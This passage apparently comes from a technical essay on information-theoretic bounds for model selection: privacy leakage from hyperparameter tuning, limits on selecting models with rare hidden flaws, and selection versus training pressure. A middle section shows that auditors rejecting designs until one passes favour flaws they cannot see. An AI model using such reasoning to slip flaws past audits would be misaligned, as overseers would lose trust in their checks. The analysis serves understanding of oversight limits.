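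With ε = 0.1 and 100 runs, the factor grows from 1.1 to about 22,000. The choice still adds at most 6.6 bits about the data to what the runs already contain, because the outcomes that reveal so much are very rare. As with the faulty evaluation server, a low average does not rule out a large leak of one person's data.

Papernot and Steinke reduce the leak by drawing the number of runs at random. A poor winner may then mean only that there was a single run, so it reveals much less. With the right distribution, the factor is at most e^(2ε), or about 1.2 in this example, however many runs the team does on average. Other distributions can triple ε. The proof covers settings drawn at random, not adaptive searches. Koskela and Kulkarni (2023) say in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* that such methods still weaken privacy considerably. Their method tunes on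 only a random part of the data, which gave a better balance between privacy and accuracy in their experiments.

### Limits on rare properties

Although bits don't limit the size of an effect, they do limit how often a choice can turn up something rare. Let E be some property of a model, such as a hidden flaw, and suppose each of N candidates has it with probability at most p. Then

Pr(chosen candidate has E) ≤ N · p

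This is the union bound again, because the chosen candidate can have the flaw only if at least one candidate has it. The limit holds for any method of choosing, even if the candidates aren't independent. If p is one in a million, a candidate chosen from 200 has at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of having the flaw.

For an adaptive search with a transcript of k bits, the limit becomes

Pr(final model has E) ≤ 2^k · p

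This applies Dwork and colleagues' theorem to a flaw in the model instead of a misleading score. Here p has to limit the probability of E under every fixed transcript. With a fixed transcript, someone writes down a full list of answers before the search begins, and the team designs its trials as if the evaluation had given those answers. Whichever list the person writes down, the final model must have the flaw with probability at most p.

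The table applies both limits to searches from earlier sections, with p at one in a million.

| Search | Possible final models | Highest chance of E |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among 8 runs | 8 | 1 in 125,000 |
| Choice among 200 settings | 200 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Fixed choice of setting, seed and checkpoint | 49,600 | 1 in 20 |
| 20 yes-or-no answers | 1.05 million | No limit |
| 50 submissions with at most seven improvements | 16.1 million | No limit |

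If p is one in a million, twenty yes-or-no answers make the limit useless, because 2^20 divided by a million is more than 1. The assumed options in the OPT-175B logbook came to 198 bits. With that many, the formula gives a useful limit only if p is well below 1 in 10^59, and no experiment could establish a probability that low.

The condition on p can also fail in a short search. Suppose provers write unreadable proofs once in a million runs at ordinary settings, but nearly always when the reward for short proofs is very high. After some transcripts, the team raises that reward, and the chance of unreadable proofs is then close to 1. A search of two or three trials might be enough to produce them. A team that has measured p only at its usual settings can't use the formula for a search that leaves those settings.

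A search without a useful limit makes the flaw likely only if it favours the flaw, directly or through something that tends to accompany it. If neither the feedback nor the design of the trials is connected with the flaw, the final model is as unlikely to have it as any other model.

Kumar and Garrabrant's auditors keep rejecting designs until one looks good, which favours flaws they can't see. Suppose a new version has a one in a million chance of having a hidden flaw, and that a flawed version always looks good enough to pass the audit, while a sound one passes only 1% of the time. If each new version is independent of the last, the team goes through about 100 versions before one passes, and the accepted version has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. That is 100 times the original chance, but still small. If sound versions passed half the time, the audits would only double the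 chance.

### Is choosing weaker than training?

Selecting from a few runs is enough to get a common property. If half of all provers write in a style that auditors find convincing, and the runs are independent, eight runs will include at least one such prover 99.6% of the time. Choosing one of the eight for that style takes at most 3 bits and makes the style almost certain. Even a property that appears in one run out of 16 will appear at least once in 50 runs about 96% of the time.

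For a direct comparison with training, Mao and colleagues also did four runs from the same checkpoints in which only correct answers earned rewards. Each run produced 2,000 yes-or-no rewards, which could carry up to 2,000 bits about which answers were right, whereas choosing the best of eight coin-toss runs carries at most 3 bits.

| Checkpoint | Start | Best of eight coin-toss runs | Four runs with correct rewards |
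|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | 2.5% | 13.0% | 61.5% to 90.5% |
| Start of mid-training | 13.5% | 77.5% | 98.5% to 100% |

At the end of pre-training, choosing among eight candidates was far weaker than training, because none of them could do much arithmetic. A few billion tokens later, half of the coin-toss runs scored 59% or more, and choosing among eight achieved about three quarters of what correct rewards did. The comparison is imperfect because the coin-toss runs also used a small extra loss term, but that term doesn't depend on which answers are right.

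Kumar and Garrabrant's claim that selection exerts less pressure than training therefore holds when a property is rare among the candidates and the team chooses from a short, fixed list. It fails when the property is common, because at least one of a handful of candidates will have it and the team needs only a few bits to select that one.

It can also fail when selection happens in stages. Training can make a rare behaviour common because each update starts from the result of the last one. A team can do the same by starting each round from the previous winner. If it keeps one of eight runs in each of ten rounds, its choices can carry up to 30 bits, and the final model could have a property that none of the first eight runs showed.
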